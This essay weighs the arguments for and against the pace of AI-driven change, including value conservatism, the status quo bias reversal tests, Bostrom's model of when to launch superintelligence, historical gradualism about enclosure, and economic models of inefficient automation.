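*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) defends a broader version of the attitudinal view. People become attached to things by spending time and attention on them, and it hurts to lose what they are attached to. The attachment outlasts the thing and fades gradually, so people have more reason to restore something soon after losing it than decades later. Quigley uses Cohen's idea of accepting the given to answer the objection that attachment is a weakness people should train themselves out of. Someone always ready to leave a spouse for a slightly better one,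 for example, would never be content.

Quigley suggests that a conservative might treat a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it really is, but that tripling its value would be indefensible. Quigley also thinks value conservatism is compatible with bringing about the most good, because the pain of broken attachments counts as a harm.

Quigley does not discuss what this account implies about the pace of change. If people's work, tools and surroundings changed completely every two years, each change might hurt less than the last, because nobody would have had time to become attached to anything. That would be an improvement if only the pain of loss mattered. But if Quigley is right about contentment, people who never became attached to anything would be missing much of what makes a life go well.

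### A trade, a language and a neighbourhood

In the case of architecture, the argument about planning gives more support to a trainee than to an architect of 60, who has fewer unfinished plans and may be about to retire. Value conservatism gives more support to the older architect, who has spent decades in the profession and loves it. An 18-year-old applicant hardly knows the profession yet, but Quigley thinks people can be attached to things that have never existed, such as a dream house that someone has spent years designing. An applicant who has drawn imaginary buildings since childhood may be attached to architecture in that way.

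It is harder to say what keeping architecture would involve. Architects have already given up drawing boards for computers, and most people would say the profession survived. If software designed every building that went up, while people still designed unbuilt ones for pleasure, some would say architecture had survived and others that it had ended. Value conservatives have to decide which features of a trade make it worth keeping, and the people who practise it may disagree.

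A language fits Cohen's view better. Few Welsh speakers would exchange Welsh for a language with slightly neater grammar, and it would be strange to call that a mistake. It also makes some sense to say a language is doing well or badly depending on whether children learn it, so outsiders may have reason to care about it too. But a language lasts only if parents pass it on, and they may prefer their children to grow up speaking one that more employers use. A reason to preserve a language can justify paying for schools and broadcasts in it, but not forcing families to use it.

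A familiar way of life can turn out to be unjust. Quigley imagines people who settle in a suburb when there is nothing wrong with living there. Later, suburban housing proves to be unfair to others and bad for the climate. Quigley thinks that breaking the residents' attachments to the suburb harms them, and that this harm matters morally even if justice requires it. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that Cohen's reason for preserving things does not apply to injustice. Good things often come with injustice, as the pyramids did with slavery in ancient Egypt, and he thinks ending the injustice usually matters more than preserving the good.

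Likewise, if AI made legal advice cheap, lawyers attached to their profession could fairly ask others to take their loss into account, but they could not fairly demand that legal advice stay expensive.

### Changing people in order to keep their values

Cohen thought value conservatives should be wary of technologies that enhance human beings. John Danaher, a legal philosopher, argues that they may need such technologies to protect what they care about from automation. He has in mind the satisfaction of skilled work, citizens' ability to understand and take part in government decisions, and the sense of having achieved something oneself.

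Danaher's example is a surgeon who has spent a career mastering precise movements and learning how the body works. The hospital buys robots that are more accurate and never tire. Patients may do better, but the surgeon loses much of what gave life meaning. Danaher says the hospital could instead have invested in drugs that steady surgeons' hands, improve their concentration and reduce fatigue. That might have improved care while still leaving the work to people. He concludes that people who share Cohen's values should prioritize developing such enhancements.

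Conservatives could instead resist both the robots and the drugs. Danaher agrees that this might be ideal for them but doubts that it is feasible, because competition between firms rewards automation. He adds that enhancement improves general abilities that are useful everywhere, whereas machines will be specialized until someone builds a general machine intelligence. That advantage looks smaller in 2026, when a single AI model can prove theorems and write software. Danaher also accepts that automation may advance faster than enhancement, and he thinks this is a reason to give enhancement even higher priority. But a treatment that arrives after hospitals have replaced their surgeons would not save the surgeons' work.

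Still, Danaher's example shows that value conservatives may not be able to keep everything. The surgeon can perhaps keep the work by changing their body and brain, but will lose it otherwise. Cohen's principle gives a reason to preserve both the work and the surgeon's existing body and brain, but no way to choose between them.

### Status quo bias and the reversal tests

The case for value conservatism has so far relied heavily on intuitions about statues, dogs and bands. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord doubt that such intuitions are reliable when they favour the present. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

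There is good evidence that people tend to prefer what they already have. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a decorated mug and others a large bar of Swiss chocolate, then let them swap. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord admit that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, in which case keeping them would not be a mistake.

Fondness is less likely to explain the results of a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with the more reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper service that the other group had. Among customers with the less reliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. People may similarly resist new inventions at first and later accept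 them. According to *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, people first saw coffee as an unacceptable drug, and some countries banned it.

Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe way to raise human intelligence, which many people think would do more harm than good. Their reversal test checks whether a judgement like this comes from status quo bias:

1. Someone judges that raising a quantity, such as intelligence, would make things worse overall.
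2. Ask whether lowering it would also make things worse.
3. If the answer is yes, the person believes that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than levels slightly above or below it.
4. Only a few of the possible levels are local optima, so the person should explain why the present level happens to be one of them.
5. If the person has no good explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

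There can be good reasons to keep things as they are. Evolution may already have set a trait at its best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. The burden of switching may outweigh the benefit, which could be a reason for Americans to keep their old units even though the metric system is better. A change may also risk a large loss for a small gain. Or someone may hold that people have no duty to create happier people or to become very different people themselves.

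Bostrom and Ord designed a second test, the double reversal test, to take all such reasons into account at once. It works through a story:

1. A poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Most people would want to use it.
2. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. The therapy still works, so people will become more intelligent than they were at the start.
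3. Ask whether anyone should put more poison in the water to prevent this. Almost nobody would say yes.
4. Leaving the water clean has the same result as giving the therapy to people who never drank the poison. So anyone who would leave it clean has a strong reason to support the therapy in ordinary circumstances too.

Schools, laws and families would have to adjust to more intelligent people in either case. So someone who would leave the water clean has already judged the benefits worth the transition costs.

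### If faster AI is worse, is slower AI worse too?

People who think AI should not advance faster than it does today can apply the reversal test to this view by asking whether a slower pace would also be worse.

Many critics of AI think a slower pace would be better. They pass the test, because they don't favour the present pace. They may still have to explain why waiting longer for AI's benefits would be good, but they cannot be guilty of status quo bias about pace.

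People who think faster change would be worse, and slower change would be worse too, need to explain why today's pace happens to be about right. It results from how much investors spend, how many chips factories can make and how hard companies compete. Nobody chose it to suit people's careers or children's schooling. It has also changed, so someone content with the pace of AI in both 2016 and 2026 may simply approve of whatever the pace is. The same goes for enthusiasts who oppose any slowdown but see no need to speed up.

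Bostrom and Ord accept that their reversal test gives a less clear result for large changes than for small ones, because the wide range between a large increase and a large decrease is more likely to contain the best level. Someone could reject both a complete halt to progress and MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario of a century of progress in ten years without being biased. Asking about a pace 10% faster or slower than today's is a better test for bias.

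Bostrom and Ord point out that "the status quo" can mean either the present level of something or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. The two meanings differ in the case of AI, because AI will go on changing how people live if nobody intervenes. A person who opposes regulation because they think technology should take its course may therefore be just as biased towards the status quo as a person who wants to keep the old high street.

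The double reversal test also gives less clear results for pace than for intelligence. Suppose an earthquake destroys chip factories and halves the pace of AI, and governments pay for more efficient software that restores it. Years later the factories reopen, so AI will advance at twice its original pace. Someone who would let it do so has a reason to support doubling the pace today. But holding AI to its original pace would not be absurd in the way that poisoning a reservoir would be.

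The story can also be reversed. Suppose a discovery threatens to double the pace of AI, and governments prevent this by limiting how much computing power companies can use. Later the discovery stops helping, and the limits, still in place, hold AI to half its original pace. Anyone who would keep the limits then has a reason to support such limits today.

The pace of change may be more like height than intelligence. Bostrom and Ord see little point in making everyone four inches taller, because clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people's present height and extra height has no obvious benefit that would outweigh the cost of changing them. Similarly, seven-year training courses, 25-year mortgages and pension schemes suit a world that changes at a certain pace. But people designed most of them before modern AI existed, so if they give us a reason to prefer any pace, it is one slower than today's.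 And unlike extra height, faster progress could bring large benefits.

The burden of adjusting is therefore the most serious of the reasons to resist a faster pace that survive both tests. Bostrom and Ord play down this burden in the case of intelligence because people would bear it once and benefit permanently. With AI, people may have to adjust again and again. If the same changes were going to happen anyway, a faster pace would add to the total burden only if each change did more damage when it came soon after the last. This is plausible, since slow change in farming let many farmers retire without anyone having to replace them, but the tests cannot settle whether it is true.

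In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*), Clarke (2016) criticises the reversal test more generally. He argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify the test and clarify what its burden of proof requires. He also thinks that they missed a way to meet this burden, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they believed.

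The test may be of limited use for judging the pace of AI. Someone might want AI to speed up drug discovery but to change schools more slowly. If asked only about AI's overall pace, this person might reject both a faster and a slower one, and so appear to favour the status quo, even though they want the pace to change in both areas.

### When favouring the status quo is rational

In his 2015 article, Nebel questions whether favouring the status quo is a mistake. He begins with the Coca-Cola Company, which in 1985 replaced its original drink with New Coke, a sweeter version that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers were angry because the company had withdrawn the old drink, not because they disliked the new taste.

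Nebel thinks that the many economists who assume such preferences are irrational cannot easily say why. Suppose rational preferences only have to be well informed and not arbitrary. People still favour the status quo when they have all the relevant information, and it is not obviously arbitrary to care that something exists now, any more than it is to care that something is one's own.

Other philosophers hold that a preference is rational when it responds to good reasons provided by the thing preferred. Nebel argues that Cohen's principle supplies such a reason. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Nobody would call Job biased for wishing that the first ones had lived. He has a reason to prefer them that he would not have if they had never existed.

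This gives people a partial answer to the reversal test. They can say that a change in either direction would damage something valuable that exists, such as a way of life. Nebel calls the answer partial because the benefits of a change may still outweigh the reason to preserve what exists. He also warns that people may use Cohen's principle to excuse a preference for the status quo that they would have had anyway.

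This answer will not persuade anyone who rejects Cohen's principle, which Nebel says he has not tried to defend against objections. Critics can reply that the principle is itself a product of status quo bias. Pugh and colleagues have raised this suspicion, and Nebel shares it. But he denies that all such bias is irrational, and Job's case supports him.

Nebel's traffic example shows where the principle gives no support. A genie offers to switch Britain to driving on the right at no cost, replacing the road signs and giving every driver memories of driving on the right. Without transition costs, there seems to be no reason to keep driving on the left. When Sweden made the switch in real life, its drivers lost little of value besides the effort of switching. People's jobs, skills and customs fall somewhere between Job's children and the side of the road. To show that a preference for keeping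 one of them is more than a habit, a person has to say what is valuable about it besides the fact that it already exists.

Philosophers also worry that people come to prefer whatever they have, however bad it is. The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of a housewife who adjusts her wishes to fit her husband's domination. Nebel replies that she has strong reasons not to want domination, whatever she has grown used to. Even so, people who live with AI will probably grow attached to their world, as people today are to theirs. If nobody in 2060 wants to go back, that may be evidence that their world is worth keeping, but their parents could still have lost something when it replaced the old one.

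## The view that delay costs more than disruption

Someone can accept that fast change breaks plans and destroys things worth keeping, and still think slowing it down would do more harm. An old argument for this view is that societies improve only if people are free to upset one another's expectations. A newer one is that AI may cure diseases, so people will die waiting for cures if it is delayed.

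### Why free societies disappoint people

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to try "experiments of living", because nobody can tell which ways of life are good until someone has tried them. He acknowledged that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's wasted effort. But he thought society rightly recognises "no right, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to escape this kind of suffering, and should step in only against fraud, treachery or force. By that standard, an architect who loses clients to better software has no more grounds for complaint than one who loses them to a better architect.

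But Mill had in mind experiments that some people try while others watch and decide whether to copy them. If AI changed work everywhere within a few years, nobody would still be living the old way for comparison, and few people could opt out. Mill's argument supports the freedom to build and use AI more clearly than it supports a change that reaches everyone at once.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought upheaval was essential to capitalism. In *Creative Destruction*, a chapter of a book first published in 1942, he describes capitalism as an evolutionary process in which new products and methods keep destroying older industries (Schumpeter, 1950). He wanted people to judge it over decades or centuries because its results take a long time to appear. That is a sensible way to judge an economic system, but a person has only one working life. He also saw some value in slowing a collapse, and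 wrote in the next chapter that it is pointless to preserve obsolete industries forever but worthwhile to turn a rout into an orderly retreat.

Friedrich Hayek valued stable law because it lets people plan, but he argued in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, published in the 1970s, that markets cannot offer the same stability and that the law can protect only some expectations. It can assure a baker that nobody will take the oven, but not that customers will keep buying bread at today's price. Falling prices and incomes lead people to switch to work that others want more. If a government guaranteed every baker's income, bakers would have no reason to switch, and other people would have to adjust instead. Hayek concluded that people's plans fit together as well as they do only because some plans keep failing.

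This shows that no society could honour every expectation, but it doesn't settle how many can fail at once before people lose the broader expectation of stability that Räikkä described. Hayek also accepted a guaranteed minimum income outside the market, which would protect people's livelihoods but not their trades.

### A risky operation

Nick Bostrom, who helped devise the reversal test, has tried to calculate the harm of waiting to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when people should launch it if it might kill everyone but might also cure ageing. Because about 170,000 people die every day, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and who may get a better surgeon by waiting but may die first.

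Bostrom takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal perspective would also count everyone who might live in the future. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book, already notes that the person-affecting perspective favours speed, because advanced technology may save people who would otherwise die this century. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, from the impersonal perspective, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make human extinction less likely.

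His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes the average person would live 40 more years without it, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year, the level for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (one divided by 0.07%).

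If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, people can expect to live (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. That is more than 40 years if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general version allows life to become better as well as longer. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching now increases quality-adjusted life expectancy if:

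x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The highest risk worth taking depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 more years instead of 40, that limit would fall to about 33%. If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise to 67%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* labels these figures "acceptable" risks in its tables, but Bostrom writes in the paper's online discussion that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. He means only that, under these assumptions, life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%.

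### How long to wait

Most of the paper is about when to launch. Safety research makes a catastrophe less likely over time, but in the model about 2.5% of people die each year before launch. The best time to launch is when another year of research would save less expected life than would be lost to that year's deaths. The table gives some of Bostrom's results for different starting risks. Safety progress of 10% a year means researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

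| Safety progress | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% a year | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% a year | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% a year | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. If progress is fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if it is extremely slow, waiting achieves little. Bostrom's formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19% if safety progress is 10% a year, or to about 3% if it is 50% a year.

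Some of these results depend heavily on the assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best choice in the simple model is to launch now. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best wait is 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch now. If each extra year of life is also worth slightly less than the one before, the best wait is 4.4 years. With safety progress of 10% a year, all four versions give waits of roughly 7 to 11 years.

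Bostrom then separates the time it takes to build superintelligence from any pause before people use it. He favors building quickly and then pausing, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because he expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. Safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk a year until the system exists, then removes it at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve. The best pause is 1.3 years. If developers could build the system immediately, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

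*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives reasons to pause earlier. In its main model, an early month of pause is worth more than a late one, because later the existing systems are already dangerous and there is less future risk for new knowledge to reduce. In its rapid-progress scenario, a pause that starts after about the sixteenth month does more harm than good. But the paper acknowledges that a late pause could be better if stronger models make safety research much more productive, as Bostrom expects.

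Bostrom's strategy would be hard on people planning a career. Development would go as fast as possible, with a pause only once the technology existed. A pause of 1.3 years might give safety researchers enough time, but training as an architect takes much longer.

### Adding disruption to the calculation

Bostrom's model includes the quality of life before and after superintelligence, but not what people lose in between. Two launches on the same date would count as equally good even if one ruined most people's careers and the other let them adjust gradually.

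Bostrom does discuss disruption elsewhere in the paper. He notes that AI slightly weaker than superintelligence could destabilise politics or help to start a war, and treats this as a reason for a shorter pause. He points out that laws against layoffs would probably slow AI, and thinks people should consider that effect when judging such laws. He also warns that a brief pause for "social adjustments" could turn into a permanent ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended, before people had learned to live with weaker systems. That would make a badly designed pause more disruptive than steady progress.

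Suppose again that AI carries no risk of catastrophe. On Bostrom's figures, a year's delay would then shorten the average person's expected life by about 34 years, because 2.5% of people would die during that year and each would otherwise have lived another 1,400 years. Disruption would justify the delay only if it were worse for the average person than losing those 34 years, and few people would give up that much life to save a career.

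But if AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, a person loses about six months from a year's delay. Even if AI offers 1,400 years of life, a person who discounts the future by 3% a year loses the equivalent of only about nine months, or two and a half years if life would also become twice as good. Someone whose life is 10% worse for a decade after losing a career loses the equivalent of about one year. If a year's delay could spare most people that loss, it would be worthwhile in some of these cases but not others. The argument against delay therefore depends on how much AI would lengthen or improve life, and how much people value years that are centuries away.

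These estimates assume that slowing AI by a year would delay cures by a year. The real delay could be shorter, because new drugs also have to go through slow clinical trials.

### Living in a world people understand

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want "to live in a world which they understand".

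Bostrom replied that AI could help with understanding, by explaining things better and perhaps by enhancing people's minds. He added that most people already can't explain how their devices work or, to some extent, how their institutions do, and that even highly educated people lack a theory of quantum gravity. People use these devices and institutions as black boxes with "somewhat understandable affordances", meaning they know roughly what they can do with them.

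He is right that people can live well without knowing how things work inside. Most homebuyers couldn't explain how a bank sets its mortgage rates, but they know what happens if they stop paying and roughly how long the mortgage will last. They can plan around a system they don't understand as long as it keeps behaving the same way. If the world changed quickly, people could lose this practical knowledge. They might no longer know what a qualification leads to, or what to teach their children.

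AI could restore some of people's ability to plan. A good AI adviser might explain a new pension system to a worker better than any official letter. It might also forecast which skills will last, though forecasting gets harder the faster things change. And people still need time to learn. If the pension system changed every year, the worker would need a new explanation each time and might never know enough to choose a retirement date. Enhancement might help people keep up, but only by changing them, as with Danaher's surgeon.

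Bostrom's reply therefore answers the complaint that AI will fill the world with technology people don't understand, but it does much less to answer people who fear they won't know how to manage everyday life.

### Preferences and future generations

The mathematician Olle Häggström also accuses Bostrom of counting well-being but not preferences. In *Full speed ahead!*, he guesses that most ordinary people, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but Bostrom's model does not account for such preferences. Häggström also complains that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent.

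Bostrom answers that a patient can make the final decision about an operation and still want someone to work out the odds. He also notes that people's stated preferences may rest on mistaken beliefs about AI or about their own interests. That is possible, but it does not show that the people who turn down the offer are the mistaken ones. Someone may understand what a life of 1,400 years would be like and still prefer an ordinary life in a familiar society.

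There is some evidence that people in old age want more time than they expected to want when they were young and healthy. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Relatives and others who made decisions for the patients underestimated how much the patients wanted to live. This is a good reason to take old people's wish for more time seriously, but it doesn't show that they want to live for centuries.

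Other critics object that the paper leaves out the future of humanity. Oliver Habryka argued in the online discussion that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had estimated that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people should accept more.

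Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting perspective as a complete view, but that it may be part of one. He also thinks governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

Another participant in the discussion tested the effect of people giving up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years, while life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. Every launch date in Bostrom's basic table moved back by at least four years. So even modest concern for future people greatly weakens the case for hurrying when AI is dangerous.

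If AI is safe, future generations matter less to the argument, because they will probably exist whatever the pace of change. Their interests still give some support to slower change, because a ten-year delay would make little difference to someone born in 2300, whereas a language or craft that died out because of rapid change would be gone for them too.

### The claims of the sick and the poor

Some people can wait longer than others. A 70-year-old with heart disease might die during a five-year delay that an 18-year-old would almost certainly survive. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less time left or less to lose. Many moral theories give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off, and he thinks policymakers who did the same would have a further reason to hurry.

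Bostrom points out that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in average remaining years but doesn't close it, so they are no better able to wait.

Old people's claims depend partly on how long a full life is. Some people think anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Bostrom accepts that this would favour a much later launch, since the young would have more to lose. But he suspects the idea appeals to people mainly because old age now often brings pain, loneliness and dependence. He sees no reason why extra years should stop being valuable if medicine restored people's health.

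His argument on behalf of the poor is weaker, because the model assumes everyone gets the longer life. One participant in the discussion asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires got it. The average person's remaining life would then grow by less than five hours, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to about one in 80,000. Less extreme cases would matter too. A clerk in a poor country could lose a job to AI in 2030 and die in 2045 without being able to afford the new treatments. Bostrom says the wider question of who benefits is outside the scope of his paper, but poor people have a strong claim to faster progress only if they will receive a fair share of its benefits.

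Disruption and delay also harm different age groups. The would-be architect can probably wait five years for a cure, but may lose a career if AI advances quickly. The heart patient has finished training and may have retired, so has much more to lose from delay than from disruption. A government that chose a pace that let the architect plan would be asking the patient to bear a much greater risk.

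### Illness and death also wreck plans

People who value being able to plan their lives also have reason to want cures quickly. A woman who develops motor neurone disease at 35 may lose her profession, her plans for her children and her old age within a few years. If the ability to plan one's life matters, her loss counts at least as much as that of an architect whose job disappears. Slower progress could protect some people's plans but leave others to lose theirs to illness.

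One answer is that people have always planned for death. They write wills and buy life insurance, and insurers can predict fairly accurately how many 35-year-olds will die in a given year. Nobody has comparable figures for how many professions AI will end. But while insurance can support the woman's family, it can't give her back the life she had planned.

A different answer is that disruption takes away something people have, while delay only withholds something new. Participants in the discussion of Bostrom's paper disagreed about whether this difference matters. One argued that a government that stops AI companies from finding a cure harms patients, much as someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head would. Another replied that the disease causes the harm, and that patients have no right to discoveries that scientists have not yet made.

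The distinction may affect who is to blame and who owes compensation, but people who argue from the value of planning cannot use it to dismiss the losses of the sick. If Raz's man in the pit has suffered a serious loss, so has someone whose life is cut short by a disease that nobody caused.

The conflict would be milder if researchers could find cures without AI transforming everything else. Bostrom accepts that specialised AI, or medical research without AI, might produce such cures. He thinks that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years, since most people alive today would live to see superintelligence arrive. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away, but he does not estimate its likelihood. The argument that sick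 people need AI to advance quickly in every field weakens as such a breakthrough becomes more likely.

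## The view that change is acceptable if it is slow enough

Patients waiting for a cure need medical research to go faster, but they don't need schools, law firms and architects' offices to change at the same speed. Gradualists can accept that software will one day design most buildings, and still object if this happens before the people who design them now have had time to find something else to do.

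### The Crown and the enclosures

The classic argument for gradualism is about the enclosure of land in England. From the late fifteenth century, English landlords fenced off open fields and common land, and many turned ploughed land into pasture for sheep. Polanyi (1944), in *The Great Transformation*, accepts that this made the country richer. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land, and the wool supplied a cloth industry that prepared the way for the cotton mills. But sheep need few workers, and landlords pulled down houses that poor families had long regarded as their own.

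From the 1490s to the 1640s, the Crown tried to stop landlords from depopulating the countryside through enclosure. Polanyi disagreed with nineteenth-century historians, who thought the Crown's laws had been useless because enclosure went ahead anyway. He argued that a law that fails to stop a change may still slow it, and that the "rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction". In his view, governments often cannot choose the direction of change but may be able to choose its rate.

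Polanyi thought slowing enclosure mattered because it gave people time to adjust. The wool trade eventually created work for spinners and weavers, including some of the people it had driven off the land. But a ploughman evicted in 1500 could not live on a weaving job that reached his village in 1540. Polanyi therefore compared how fast a change destroys livelihoods with how fast people can find new ones. He also thought that if the immediate effect of a change is harmful, people should treat the harm as lasting until someone shows otherwise.

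The history supports this argument less than Polanyi suggests. He concedes that the laws never seem to have seriously obstructed enclosure. Landlords got their own servants onto the juries, and some escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a pasture. If evasion was that easy, it is hard to see how the laws held enclosure back. Polanyi is right that a law can slow a change without stopping it, but that does not show that these laws slowed enclosure.

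Historians also disagree about why enclosure happened. Bradley (1918), in *The Enclosures in England*, argued that wool was cheap compared with wheat at the time, and that in the seventeenth century landowners were turning pasture into ploughland as well as ploughland into pasture. She attributed both changes to the condition of the soil. If the fields were worn out, laws that kept people ploughing them helped those people less than Polanyi thought.

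Mayhew's *Markets to Market to Protection* describes several other disputes about Polanyi's book, including one over his claim that markets played only a minor part in earlier economies. That claim matters here because Polanyi thought replacement jobs could be taken for granted only in a market economy. The more Tudor England already worked like one, the more likely it is that weaving jobs would have appeared in time without the Crown's help.

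Dale explains in *Karl Polanyi's The Great Transformation* that Polanyi blamed later protective measures, such as tariffs, for worsening slumps even as they shielded people from markets. Gradualists therefore need to show that slowing a particular change would do more good than harm.

### Laws and customs that fall behind

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave a reason why fast change might harm a whole society, not only the people who lose their livelihoods. In *Social Change* (1922), he argued that the parts of a culture depend on one another but change at different speeds. Inventions usually come first, and the laws and customs that suit them come later, a delay he called cultural lag.

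One of his examples was factory accidents. Machines injured many American workers in the late nineteenth century, but courts went on applying rules developed for small workshops and hand tools. Injured workers often got nothing unless they could prove that their employer was at fault. Most states introduced compensation schemes only in the 1910s, too late for a generation of injured workers. The economist Joseph Stiglitz similarly writes in his foreword to Polanyi's book that rapid change destroys old safety nets before societies have developed new ones.

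Institutions could sometimes reduce cultural lag by moving faster, so the lag is not always a reason to slow technology down. American states, for example, could have passed their compensation laws in 1880. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some institutions can move only as fast as people can think and deliberate. Even then, slowing technology helps only if institutions use the extra time. If a parliament acts only once a problem is severe, slower technology will delay the reform along with the problem.

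It can also be hard to say when a law has caught up. If people disagree about what architects should be liable for when software designs a building, they will also disagree about whether the law is behind.

### A thousand workers

A simple example shows the possible benefits and the drawbacks of slowing a change. Suppose software can do the jobs of 1,000 people who draw building plans, and other employers can hire 100 of them at the end of each year.

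If firms replace all 1,000 people at once, all of them are out of work in the first year, 900 in the second, and so on down to 100 in the tenth. Together they lose 5,500 years of work. If firms instead replace 100 people at the start of each year, each person waits one year for a new job, and together they lose 1,000 years of work, which is 4,500 fewer.

Going slowly also delays the benefits. In the fast case, the software does 1,000 jobs for ten years, or 10,000 job-years. In the slow case, it does 100 jobs in the first year, 200 in the second and all 1,000 only in the tenth, which comes to 5,500 job-years. Going slowly gives up 4,500 job-years of automation and prevents the same number of years out of work, so it is worthwhile only if a year out of work does more harm than a year of automation does good.

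Suppose each job pays £30,000 a year, and software that does the same work costs £12,000. A firm that automates a job saves £18,000 a year, while the person who used to do it loses £30,000. Going slowly is then worth £12,000 for each of the 4,500 years, or £54 million in total. Firms will still want to go fast, because they don't bear the workers' losses. But if better software made each automated job yield £80,000 a year, going slowly would cost £225 million more than it saved. The case for slowing is strongest when the new technology is only a little better than the people it replaces.

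The best pace also depends on how fast people can move to other work. The table follows the same 1,000 jobs for twenty years.

| Time firms take to replace the workers | Years of work lost | Job-years automated within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 5,500 | 20,000 |
| 5 years | 3,500 | 18,000 |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 15,500 |
| 20 years | 1,000 | 10,500 |

Once firms are replacing only 100 people a year, slowing down further doesn't reduce unemployment, and it gives up another 5,000 job-years of automation. So the example supports slowing a change to the speed at which people can find new work, but no further.

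It also assumes that displaced workers compete for a fixed 100 vacancies a year, so they wait longer when more of them are looking. If each person instead had a 10% chance of finding work in any year, however many others were looking, they would wait ten years on average at either pace. Slower change would then mostly postpone their unemployment. It could still help by letting some of them retire first and letting young people choose other work, as happened in farming.

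### Why firms may automate too fast

Displaced workers may have reason to want slower automation even if they don't compete for the same few vacancies. In the economic model in *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024), the problem is that people cannot borrow.

In their model, workers in an automated occupation get a chance to move only now and then. Some spend time unemployed or retraining when they move, and all of them lose some skill. Their income falls at first and partly recovers later. They would like to borrow against the later income, but lenders will not let them, so they cut their spending. An extra £1,000 is therefore worth much more to them in the first year than in the fifteenth.

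Firms compare costs and profits in different years using the market interest rate, which does not reflect how much displaced workers need money early on, so they automate more than would be best for firms and workers taken together. A tax on automation keeps wages higher in the early years, when the money matters most. In the simplest version of the model, a tax combined with measures to help people change jobs makes displaced workers better off and leaves everyone else no worse off. So even a government that does not care about equality has a reason to slow automation.

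To estimate the best speed, Beraja and Zorzi fitted a more detailed model to the American economy since 1980, when routine occupations employed 56% of workers. In the model, half of the eventual automation happens within 16 years if there is no tax, compared with 22 years at the best speed. The tax that achieves this speed starts at about 5%, rises to about 7% over a decade and is close to zero by the twenty-fifth year.

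In the detailed model, the slowdown raises overall welfare by the equivalent of a 0.20% increase in people's consumption. Workers in the automated occupations gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%.

These figures are much smaller than the ones that first attracted attention. In a 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi put the gain at 4%, and Olson (2022) reported in a news release that automation should go at half its current speed. The published gain is a twentieth of the draft's, and a half-life of 22 years instead of 16 slows automation by about a quarter.

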